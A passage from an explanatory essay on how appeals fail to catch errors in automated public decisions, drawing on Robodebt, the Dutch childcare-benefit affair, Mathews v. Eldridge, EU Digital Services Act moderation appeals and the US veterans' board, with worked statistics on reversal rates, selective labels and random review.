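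A tribunal may identify a wider problem but be unable to fix it. *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets*, in Accountants Daily, reports that a tribunal called the automatic use of tax refunds to repay welfare debts a "systemic issue" but dismissed the taxpayer's case because it had no power to review the decision. The Royal Commission had proposed that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. In March 2026, the MP Chaney (2026) was still calling for one in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

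### When the court upholds the harsh rule

In the Dutch childcare-benefit affair, appeals failed for a different reason. *Driemaal is geen scheepsrecht* (Van de Beeten and Van de Beeten, 2021) explains that the tax authority took an "all-or-nothing" approach, which it based on the Childcare Act. Parents who could not prove that they had paid all their childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. In one case reported by the tax publisher Nextens, the authority relied on a difference of 115 euros. Some parents had to repay more than 10,000 euros.

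Parents could appeal as far as the Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for such disputes. For years, the court accepted the authority's approach. Besselink, in a Dutch law journal, criticised it for helping to maintain a practice that, in Besselink's view, the statute did not require. In October 2019 the court changed its position and gave much more weight to the financial harm repayment would cause. Nextens reported that the ruling affected hundreds of pending cases.

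The court later concluded that it could and should have changed its strict approach earlier, and the Council of State (Raad van State) apologised to the parents. Precedent had made the error worse, because each ruling for the authority gave lower courts a reason to reject the next parent's appeal. A housing tribunal could set a similar precedent if it accepted a model's score as proof of a partnership. Claimants would then need a way to challenge the tribunal's rule as well as the model.

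### Finding the other people affected

Once an appeal reveals a general fault, the office running the system should look for other people affected by it. This was relatively easy with Robodebt, because the fault was a written formula and the department could identify the debts that depended on it. With a learned system, the office may have to rerun old decisions. Suppose a tribunal rules that a joint account used only for household bills is not evidence of a partnership, and 200 refused claimants have joint accounts. The office reruns the model without that information, and 70 of the claimants fall below the threshold for refusal. Those 70 refusals depended on the account, so the office should reopen them first.

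The case of the claimant with the brother is harder to generalise from. The office that handled her claim has no searchable field for family relationships, so it may have to write to everyone it refused because of a suspected partner and ask whether that person was a relative. People who never appealed may not answer the letter either, and if only 30% of those wrongly refused reply, the other 70% will still go without their money.

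The office could avoid this by correcting cases automatically, as the Australian government did when it cancelled averaged debts. But automatic correction may also benefit people whose original decisions were correct. Some Robodebt recipients, for example, probably did owe money. The Raad van State saw similar trade-offs when the Dutch government proposed extending compensation to more people affected by the childcare-benefit affair. It called the scheme coarse and generous, and warned of growing imbalances and further delays. A broad remedy is easier to justify when checking each case would cost more than the money at stake.

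### Changing or suspending the system

Reopening old cases does not prevent new mistakes. The simplest permanent correction is often a rule that overrides the model. For example, the office could forbid refusals when the other adult is the claimant's brother. The Australian government announced a rule of this kind in November 2019, barring debts based solely on averaged income.

Changing the threshold affects many more people. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 claims that score above 0.70, 100 of them wrongly. If 300 of those claims, including 60 of the wrongly refused ones, score below 0.75, raising the threshold to 0.75 would prevent 60 wrong refusals, but the office would also pay 240 people who are not entitled. It would still refuse the woman with the brother if her score was 0.95. A threshold change makes sense when mistakes are concentrated among borderline cases, but not when the model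 is missing a decisive fact.

Before introducing any correction, the office should run the changed system on old claims whose correct results it knows. This test is especially important after retraining, because a retrained model can produce different results for people who had nothing to do with the original appeal.

If nobody yet knows how far the fault extends, the operator can suspend the system. In a later dispute over a different way of dividing income between fortnights, Australia's social services department paused recovery of debts based on that method while it awaited a Federal Court appeal against a tribunal ruling, according to The Guardian. Pausing recovery is much closer to what Estreicher and Revesz recommend. It meant the department would not collect more of the disputed debts while the court decided whether the ruling was right.

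Unlike suspending a debt system, which lets people keep their money, suspending a system that approves benefits could leave everyone waiting. To avoid this, the office could continue automatic approvals and send proposed refusals to officials. If the system wrongly refuses 100 people a week and an appeal takes six months, suspending automatic refusals could prevent up to 2,600 mistakes before the court rules.

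### Claims on behalf of a group

A collective claim can force an operator to deal with a fault it would rather correct one case at a time. The department could try to end Masterton's case by reducing her debt to zero, but it couldn't end a class action by paying one person. A group can also share the cost of lawyers and expert witnesses, which few people would pay to recover A$2,000.

But collective claims are slow and often end in a settlement before a court has decided the legal question or heard all the evidence. The Robodebt class action settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Nearly three years later, the commission published evidence that some senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement and sought further compensation (*ROBODEBT STATE OF PLAY IN SEPT 2024* (2024)). A collective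 claim is therefore a poor substitute for an operator that acts on the first well-reasoned reversal.

### Retraining on successful appeals

An office can add successful appeals to a learned system's training data so that the model learns from its mistakes, but the office knows about a mistake only if someone appealed. Suppose groups A and B each have 5,000 refusals, of which 1,000 are wrong. Of the people wrongly refused, 10% appeal in group A but only 1% in group B, perhaps because people in group B find the process harder. The office then retrains the model on the assumption that every refusal it has not reversed was correct.

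| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Corrected on appeal, at most | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong refusals still recorded as correct | 900 | 990 |
| True error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Error rate in the training data | 2% | 0.2% |

The error rate in the data is the true rate multiplied by the share of wrong refusals that the office corrects. For group A this is 20% × 10% = 2%, and for group B it is 20% × 1% = 0.2%. The model appears ten times more reliable for group B, although its true error rate is the same for both. It may learn this pattern even if its data omits each claimant's group, because details such as postcode can indicate the group.

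Retraining can then create a real inequality. Suppose it prevents five future mistakes for each correction in the data. Among the next 5,000 similar claimants in each group whom the old model would have refused, wrong refusals fall from 1,000 to 500 in group A, but only to 950 in group B. If people appeal at the same rates as before, successful appeals fall by 46%, from 110 to about 60. Total wrong refusals fall by only 27.5%, so the office will overestimate how much the model has improved.

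In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied this difficulty in bail decisions, where nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Their method relies on some judges being more lenient than others, which makes it possible to observe what some defendants do after release when a strict judge would have jailed them. A housing office whose officials vary in strictness could learn in the same way, but it would lose this source of information if it replaced them all with one model and one threshold.

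Low appeal rates are less of a problem if they are the same for everyone. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) showed that if the known positive cases are a random sample of all positive cases, a model trained on them underestimates every probability by the same factor. It can therefore still rank cases correctly. In the housing example, the positive cases are wrong refusals. If both groups appealed 1% of them, the office would underestimate its errors by a factor of 100, but it would not mistakenly conclude that one group was less likely to be wrongly refused.

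When rates differ, the bias can reinforce itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler, Neville and colleagues, 2018) models software that sends police to places where earlier patrols found crime. Because patrols find crime only where they go, the software can keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem by counting fewer of the incidents from places that patrols were likely to visit.

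The office could make a similar adjustment by counting each correction in group A as 10 mistakes and each one in group B as 100. Both groups would then have an estimated 1,000 wrong refusals. But the office can't calculate these weights from appeals alone, because it doesn't know how many people were wrongly refused and didn't appeal. The estimate for group B would also be unreliable, since seven successful appeals instead of ten would reduce it from 1,000 to 700. Weighting can't help a group in which nobody appeals, because there are no corrections to count.

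### Adding cases that nobody appealed

The office can supply the missing cases by reviewing a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone objected. If it reviews 250 of the 5,000 refusals in each group and the reviewers recognise every mistake, it should find about 50 wrong refusals in each, enough to show that the groups have similar error rates. The office could then use the sample to choose the weights for successful appeals, or train the model on the sample directly.

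Checking refusals is harder for lenders, because a bank can't observe whether an applicant would repay unless it lends to her. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus et al., 2020) proposes making some decisions partly at random, so that the decider also learns about people whom a fixed rule would always refuse. For the bank, this means risking money on some applicants it expects to default. The housing office can investigate a refused claim without paying it first, so random review mainly takes staff time.

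Appeals are still useful alongside the sample, because claimants can identify faults that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. If only 5 of the 5,000 refusals in a group involve a brother, a random sample of 250 will probably include none of them, while a single appeal could reveal the problem. Reviewers should also contact the people in the sample, because if they only reread the files, they will miss the same facts the model missed.

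## Measuring whether appeals catch the errors

A reversal rate covers only the people who appealed, so it is not enough to show how well an office decides or how well its appeals work. Operators and their critics both quote reversal rates, and they can draw opposite conclusions from the same number. If a tribunal reverses 60% of the refusals it hears, a critic can take this as proof that the office decides badly, while the office can take it as proof that its appeals work.

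In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court could choose among several reversal rates for disability benefit decisions. People who lost these benefits had to ask the agency to reconsider before they could appeal to a hearing. Groups supporting Eldridge relied on the high share of hearings that claimants won. The Court replied in a footnote that the reversal rate for all denials also mattered.

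| What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Reversals at hearings, as a share of the decisions that people appealed to a hearing | 58.6% |
| Reversals at any stage, as a share of all denials | 12.2% |
| Reversals after reconsideration, as a share of all denials | 3.3% |

The last rate leaves out reversals on reconsideration, which made up about three quarters of the total. The Court excluded them because reconsideration took a median of only two months, so people lost less while they waited.

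If all three rates describe the same cases, only about 5.6% of denials reached a hearing (3.3/58.6). Reconsideration reversed about 9%, so roughly 85% stood without a hearing. The Court called 12.2% the overall "rate of error", but that figure counts all of those unheard denials as correct. Some of the people denied may have been too ill or discouraged to continue.

As with Medicare Advantage, some reversals may have depended on new evidence rather than a mistake in judging the original file. In fiscal 1973, 30% to 40% of the appealed cases involved a new medical examination. The Court concluded that the reversal rates were relevant but not controlling, which was sensible because little could be inferred from them about people who never appealed.

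### The same reversal rate with more or fewer errors

Suppose the housing office refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Only 2% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, as do 0.5% of the rightly refused ones. The reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong refusals they see and 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong refusals | Right refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
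| Appealed | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Reversed | 18 | about 2 | about 20 |

Reviewers have corrected 18 of 1,000 wrong refusals, or 1.8%, although they reversed 31% of the refusals that were appealed (20.25/65). The reversal rate alone might suggest that the office makes many mistakes and that reviewers catch them. The share of errors corrected is the appeal rate among the wrongly refused multiplied by the share of their appeals that succeed (2% × 90%), so it can change a great deal while the reversal rate stays the same. If ten times as many people appealed, among both the wrongly and the rightly refused, the reversal rate would still be 31%, but appeals would correct 18% of the errors.

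The office can't infer the number of errors from its appeals either. It would get the same 65 appeals and 20 reversals if it had made 100 errors and 20% of the people affected had appealed, or if it had made 2,000 errors and 1% had appealed. Real appeal rates are often higher than in this example, but the Medicare Advantage figures have the same problem.

### What 400 random cases would reveal

Random review, which the office could already use to correct its training data, can also estimate the missing errors. Suppose experienced officials investigate 400 of the 9,935 unappealed refusals, chosen at random. About 980 of the unappealed refusals are wrong, so the sample should contain about 40 mistakes, an error rate of 10%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

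1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points. The office can therefore be fairly confident that between 7% and 13% of its unappealed refusals are wrong, which is roughly 700 to 1,300 people. Even if all 20 reversals on appeal were right, appeals corrected less than 3% of the errors.

If each investigation takes an hour and an official costs 30 an hour, the sample of 400 cases costs 12,000. An office with a million refusals could get almost the same margin of error from a sample of that size, so the cost need not grow with the number of decisions. The cost does grow if the office wants a separate estimate for each group of claimants. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases.

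The calculation assumes that the investigating officials are always right. If they are only as accurate as the appeal reviewers, they will recognise 36 of the 40 or so wrong refusals and wrongly count 18 of the right ones as mistakes. They would then report 54 mistakes, an error rate of more than 13%. The office can correct for this by subtracting 5 percentage points from the reported rate, because its officials count 5% of right refusals as mistakes, and then dividing by 0.85, the difference between 90% and 5%. This brings the estimate back to about 10%. The office can measure its officials' accuracy by including some files whose correct result it already knows.

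### Millions of appeals against content moderation

Social media platforms, which use software for much of their moderation, decide far more appeals than any benefits office. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to complain and requires platforms to publish data about their decisions. When a platform restricts a post or an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists its contents, including the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automated means, the rule it applied and how to seek redress. Platforms also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database and publish transparency reports with totals for each period.

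According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. A Commission spokesperson quoted by PPC Land gave a similar rate for the second half of 2024, when users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta and won 35% of the time. The Commission presents the nearly 50 million reversals as a success, but it does not report how many decisions users could have appealed or estimate how many unappealed decisions were wrong.

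The database and the reports ought to supply the first of these numbers. They have used the same categories since early 2026, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says this makes it possible to check one against the other at scale. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) made this check for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements of reasons from eight platforms. It compared how many times each platform said, in the database and in its report, that it had acted on its own initiative against breaches of its terms.

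| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |

If YouTube users had appealed 100,000 of these actions, the appeal rate would be about 59% using the database's total (about 170,000), but 0.3% using the total in YouTube's report. Even a platform's own totals can cover the wrong cases. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) warns that Meta could not always separate Facebook's data from the rest.

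It is also hard to tell how often automated decisions in particular are wrong. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes an earlier finding that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but recorded no fully automated actions in the database. Trujillo and his colleagues found the same mismatch in the newer data. X labelled almost all of its decisions as not automated, although it supposedly made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared. Anyone who used the database to compare appeals against automated decisions with appeals against human ones would be relying on labels that may be wrong.

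The reasons in the database are rarely detailed enough to identify a fault either. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) explains that each entry has 35 attributes, but most of what platforms submit only cites a breach of their terms. A researcher who found many reversals under one heading would often not know which rule the software had misapplied.

### A high accuracy figure can hide the misses

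Platforms must also report how well their automated systems perform. The reports give accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct; precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules; and recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags.

For user content other than ads, YouTube reported accuracy of 98.9% and recall of 0.15%. Both figures can be true if about 99% of the posts comply with the rules, because a system that flags almost nothing would still classify nearly every post correctly. Trujillo and colleagues treat the recall figure as an anomaly, since YouTube reported almost perfect recall for ads.

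An appeals process can have the same weakness. Its recall is the share of wrong decisions it corrects, which was 1.8% in the housing example. An office could truthfully report that 90% of its decisions were right and that its reviewers recognised 90% of the mistakes they saw, while leaving almost everyone it had wronged without a remedy.

Facebook reported precision of 96%. If that applied to all 172 million actions in its six-month report, nearly 7 million would have been wrong. A reversal rate of 30% would be consistent with this, because people whose posts complied with the rules have more reason to appeal. But Facebook measured its own precision, and *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* notes that many platforms do not clearly explain how they compile their statistics. An outside reviewer would need a random sample of the removed posts to check the 96%.

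### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the Act's independent dispute bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The Centre asked the platform for the disputed content in each case and could decide for the user by default if the platform did not send it within 30 days.

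The Centre saw the content in 2,907 of the cases it decided. It overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them (59%) and upheld it in 1,193. In another 7,378 cases, it gave the user a default decision without seeing the post or account. Users therefore won 88% of all the cases it decided, mostly by default.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) said that more than three quarters of the centre's first 1,500 or so decisions overturned the platform. If that figure includes default decisions, the rate has since risen to 88%. If it excludes them, the rate has fallen to 59%, which would suggest that the platforms have improved sharply.

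Another body, Berlin-based User Rights, has published its own figures. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares them with those of four other bodies. Two of its five authors work for User Rights and the other three for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success, but they are open about its problems. Where User Rights needed the restricted content from the platform, it decided 66% of cases on missing information.

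| Who reviewed | Cases counted | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaint systems, first two years | All 165 million appealed decisions | 30% |
| Out-of-court bodies, first half of 2025 | Closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, to March 2026 | Cases in which it saw the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, to March 2026 | All decisions, including defaults | 88% |
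| User Rights, 2025 | Cases with substantive legal review | 72% |
| User Rights, 2025 | All concluded cases | 84% |

None of these rates estimates how often platforms make mistakes, partly because the rates depend on the mix of disputes. The Centre overturned 52% of decisions to remove a post and 63% of decisions to leave up a reported post. Many disputes of the second kind came from organisations that look for hate speech, and a Slovak group called digiQ won 84% of the cases that the Centre could review. An expert group that submits clear violations will win often, however well the platform handles ordinary reports.

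The figures for suspended accounts are the least informative. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspensions, but by the end of March 2026 the Centre had seen the relevant content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It reversed 35% of those suspensions. These cases were far from a random sample, because the Centre could review only those for which platforms supplied the content, and some platforms said they could not find it. A platform could also lower its reversal rate by sending only its strongest cases, although nothing in the Centre's account shows that any platform did so.

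Winning may not change anything either, because the decisions are not binding. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three organisations that campaign against hate speech, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. RTÉ reported that by August 2025 Meta had carried out about half of the decisions against it that it had replied to, and TikTok had carried out half of 20. At User Rights, what the platform finally did with the content matched the recommended outcome in nearly 90% of TikTok's cases and about 13% of Meta's. This measure also counts disputes that the platform won or settled early, so it doesn't conflict with RTÉ's figure for TikTok. Eder and colleagues also report that 69% of complainants got what they asked for at TikTok, and below 7% at Meta.

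### When an agency grades itself

A random sample is useful only if the reviewers are trying to find errors. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputed claims for veterans' benefits, ran a quality review programme for nearly 15 years. The programme chose 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions at random, and a team of full-time lawyers read them. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

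Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the random selection as an experiment. The reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been alike on average, so any later difference would be the effect of the review. Veterans could appeal the Board's decisions to a court, so if the lawyers were catching real mistakes, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court should have rejected fewer. Across nearly 600,000 cases, the programme had no appreciable effect on either.

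The estimates were precise, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. Ho and colleagues concluded from the Board's internal records that the failure was probably "by design". The programme was supposed to both correct errors and produce an accuracy figure for the Board. Each error the lawyers flagged would make the Board look worse, which gave it a reason to define errors narrowly.

*When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that the Board claimed 94% accuracy for 2018. The Board decided 85,288 cases that year, 62% more than the year before. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), by the same four researchers, argues that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy. One of the four, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office.

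They also interviewed officials and studied internal documents at three agencies, including the Social Security Administration, which still runs the disability scheme that stopped Eldridge's payments. They found that the agencies had tried intermittently for years to decide more cases without deciding them worse. They propose combining better internal management with outside intervention and oversight by the people affected. The outside part seems essential, since the Board's own programme failed.

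Congress's audit agency, GAO, reviewed the Board again in November 2023. The Board was still checking a random sample of drafts each month for types of error it had defined itself, and it also tracked what happened to its decisions in court. GAO found that the Board had not fully assessed the causes of common errors. An operator that only counts the mistakes in its sample could also fail to learn what causes them.

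Some disagreements are not clearly errors. In GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the veterans' department acknowledged that equally competent officials could reach different decisions on the same evidence, but did not systematically measure how often this happened. An office can measure this by giving some files in its sample to two reviewers who work separately. If they disagree about 30 of 400 refusals, the office should publish that number alongside the number of errors they agree on.

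New evidence complicates the figures on veterans' claims, as it did those in *Mathews*. According to the law firm CCK Law, veterans' supplemental claims rose from 50,102 in the 2019 fiscal year to 685,669 in 2025, and about half brought at least partial relief. That doesn't mean half of the original decisions were wrong on the evidence available, because lawyers generally can't take part until after the first decision and some of the evidence arrives only later. A 2022 law also added millions of claims about toxic exposure. The figures do suggest that the first stage often fails to collect the necessary evidence, which is a fault even if the official read the file correctly.

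### What an operator should publish

Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that due process should cover how courts secure accurate decisions across large numbers of cases, as well as the procedures available to people who can use them. They are writing about civil courts in which many people have no lawyer, but the argument applies equally well to an office that refuses thousands of claims and hears appeals from a few dozen claimants. Such an office should publish these measures to show whether its appeals are catching its errors.

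| Measure | Pattern that points to a failure |
|---|---|
| Appeals as a share of all adverse decisions, for each main group of people | One group rarely appeals, although the random sample finds as many errors there as elsewhere |
| Errors in a random sample of unappealed decisions, with the margin of error | Reviewers find many errors in the sample, but appeals have corrected only a few |
| Share of known errors that appeal reviewers recognise in test files | Reviewers uphold most test files as well as most appeals, so they are probably just confirming the first decision |
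| Reasons for reversals, with defaults and settlements counted separately | Most reversals depend on documents that the office never requested, or on its failure to respond |
| Share of reversals carried out, and how long this took | People win often, but their money or accounts do not come back |
| Repeated reversals on the same ground | The same ground recurs month after month, as it did with Robodebt, because the operator corrects files and leaves the system alone |

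Each rate needs its numerator and denominator next to it. For example, Automattic's *Report Appeals* shows that the company, which owns Tumblr, rejected 2 appeals about past reports and classed the other 159 as invalid. Automattic therefore rejected 1% of the appeals it received, or 100% of those it decided.

An operator will be most tempted to leave out the random sample, because it costs money and can only add to the number of known mistakes. But the other measures are hard to interpret without it. Suppose the housing office's reversal rate falls from 31% to 20%. The office may have halved its wrong refusals from 1,000 to 500. The rate would also fall by about that much if the office still wrongly refused 1,000 people but a more confusing letter had halved the share of them who appealed. A new random sample of 400 unappealed refusals would contain about 20 errors in the first case and 40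 in the second.
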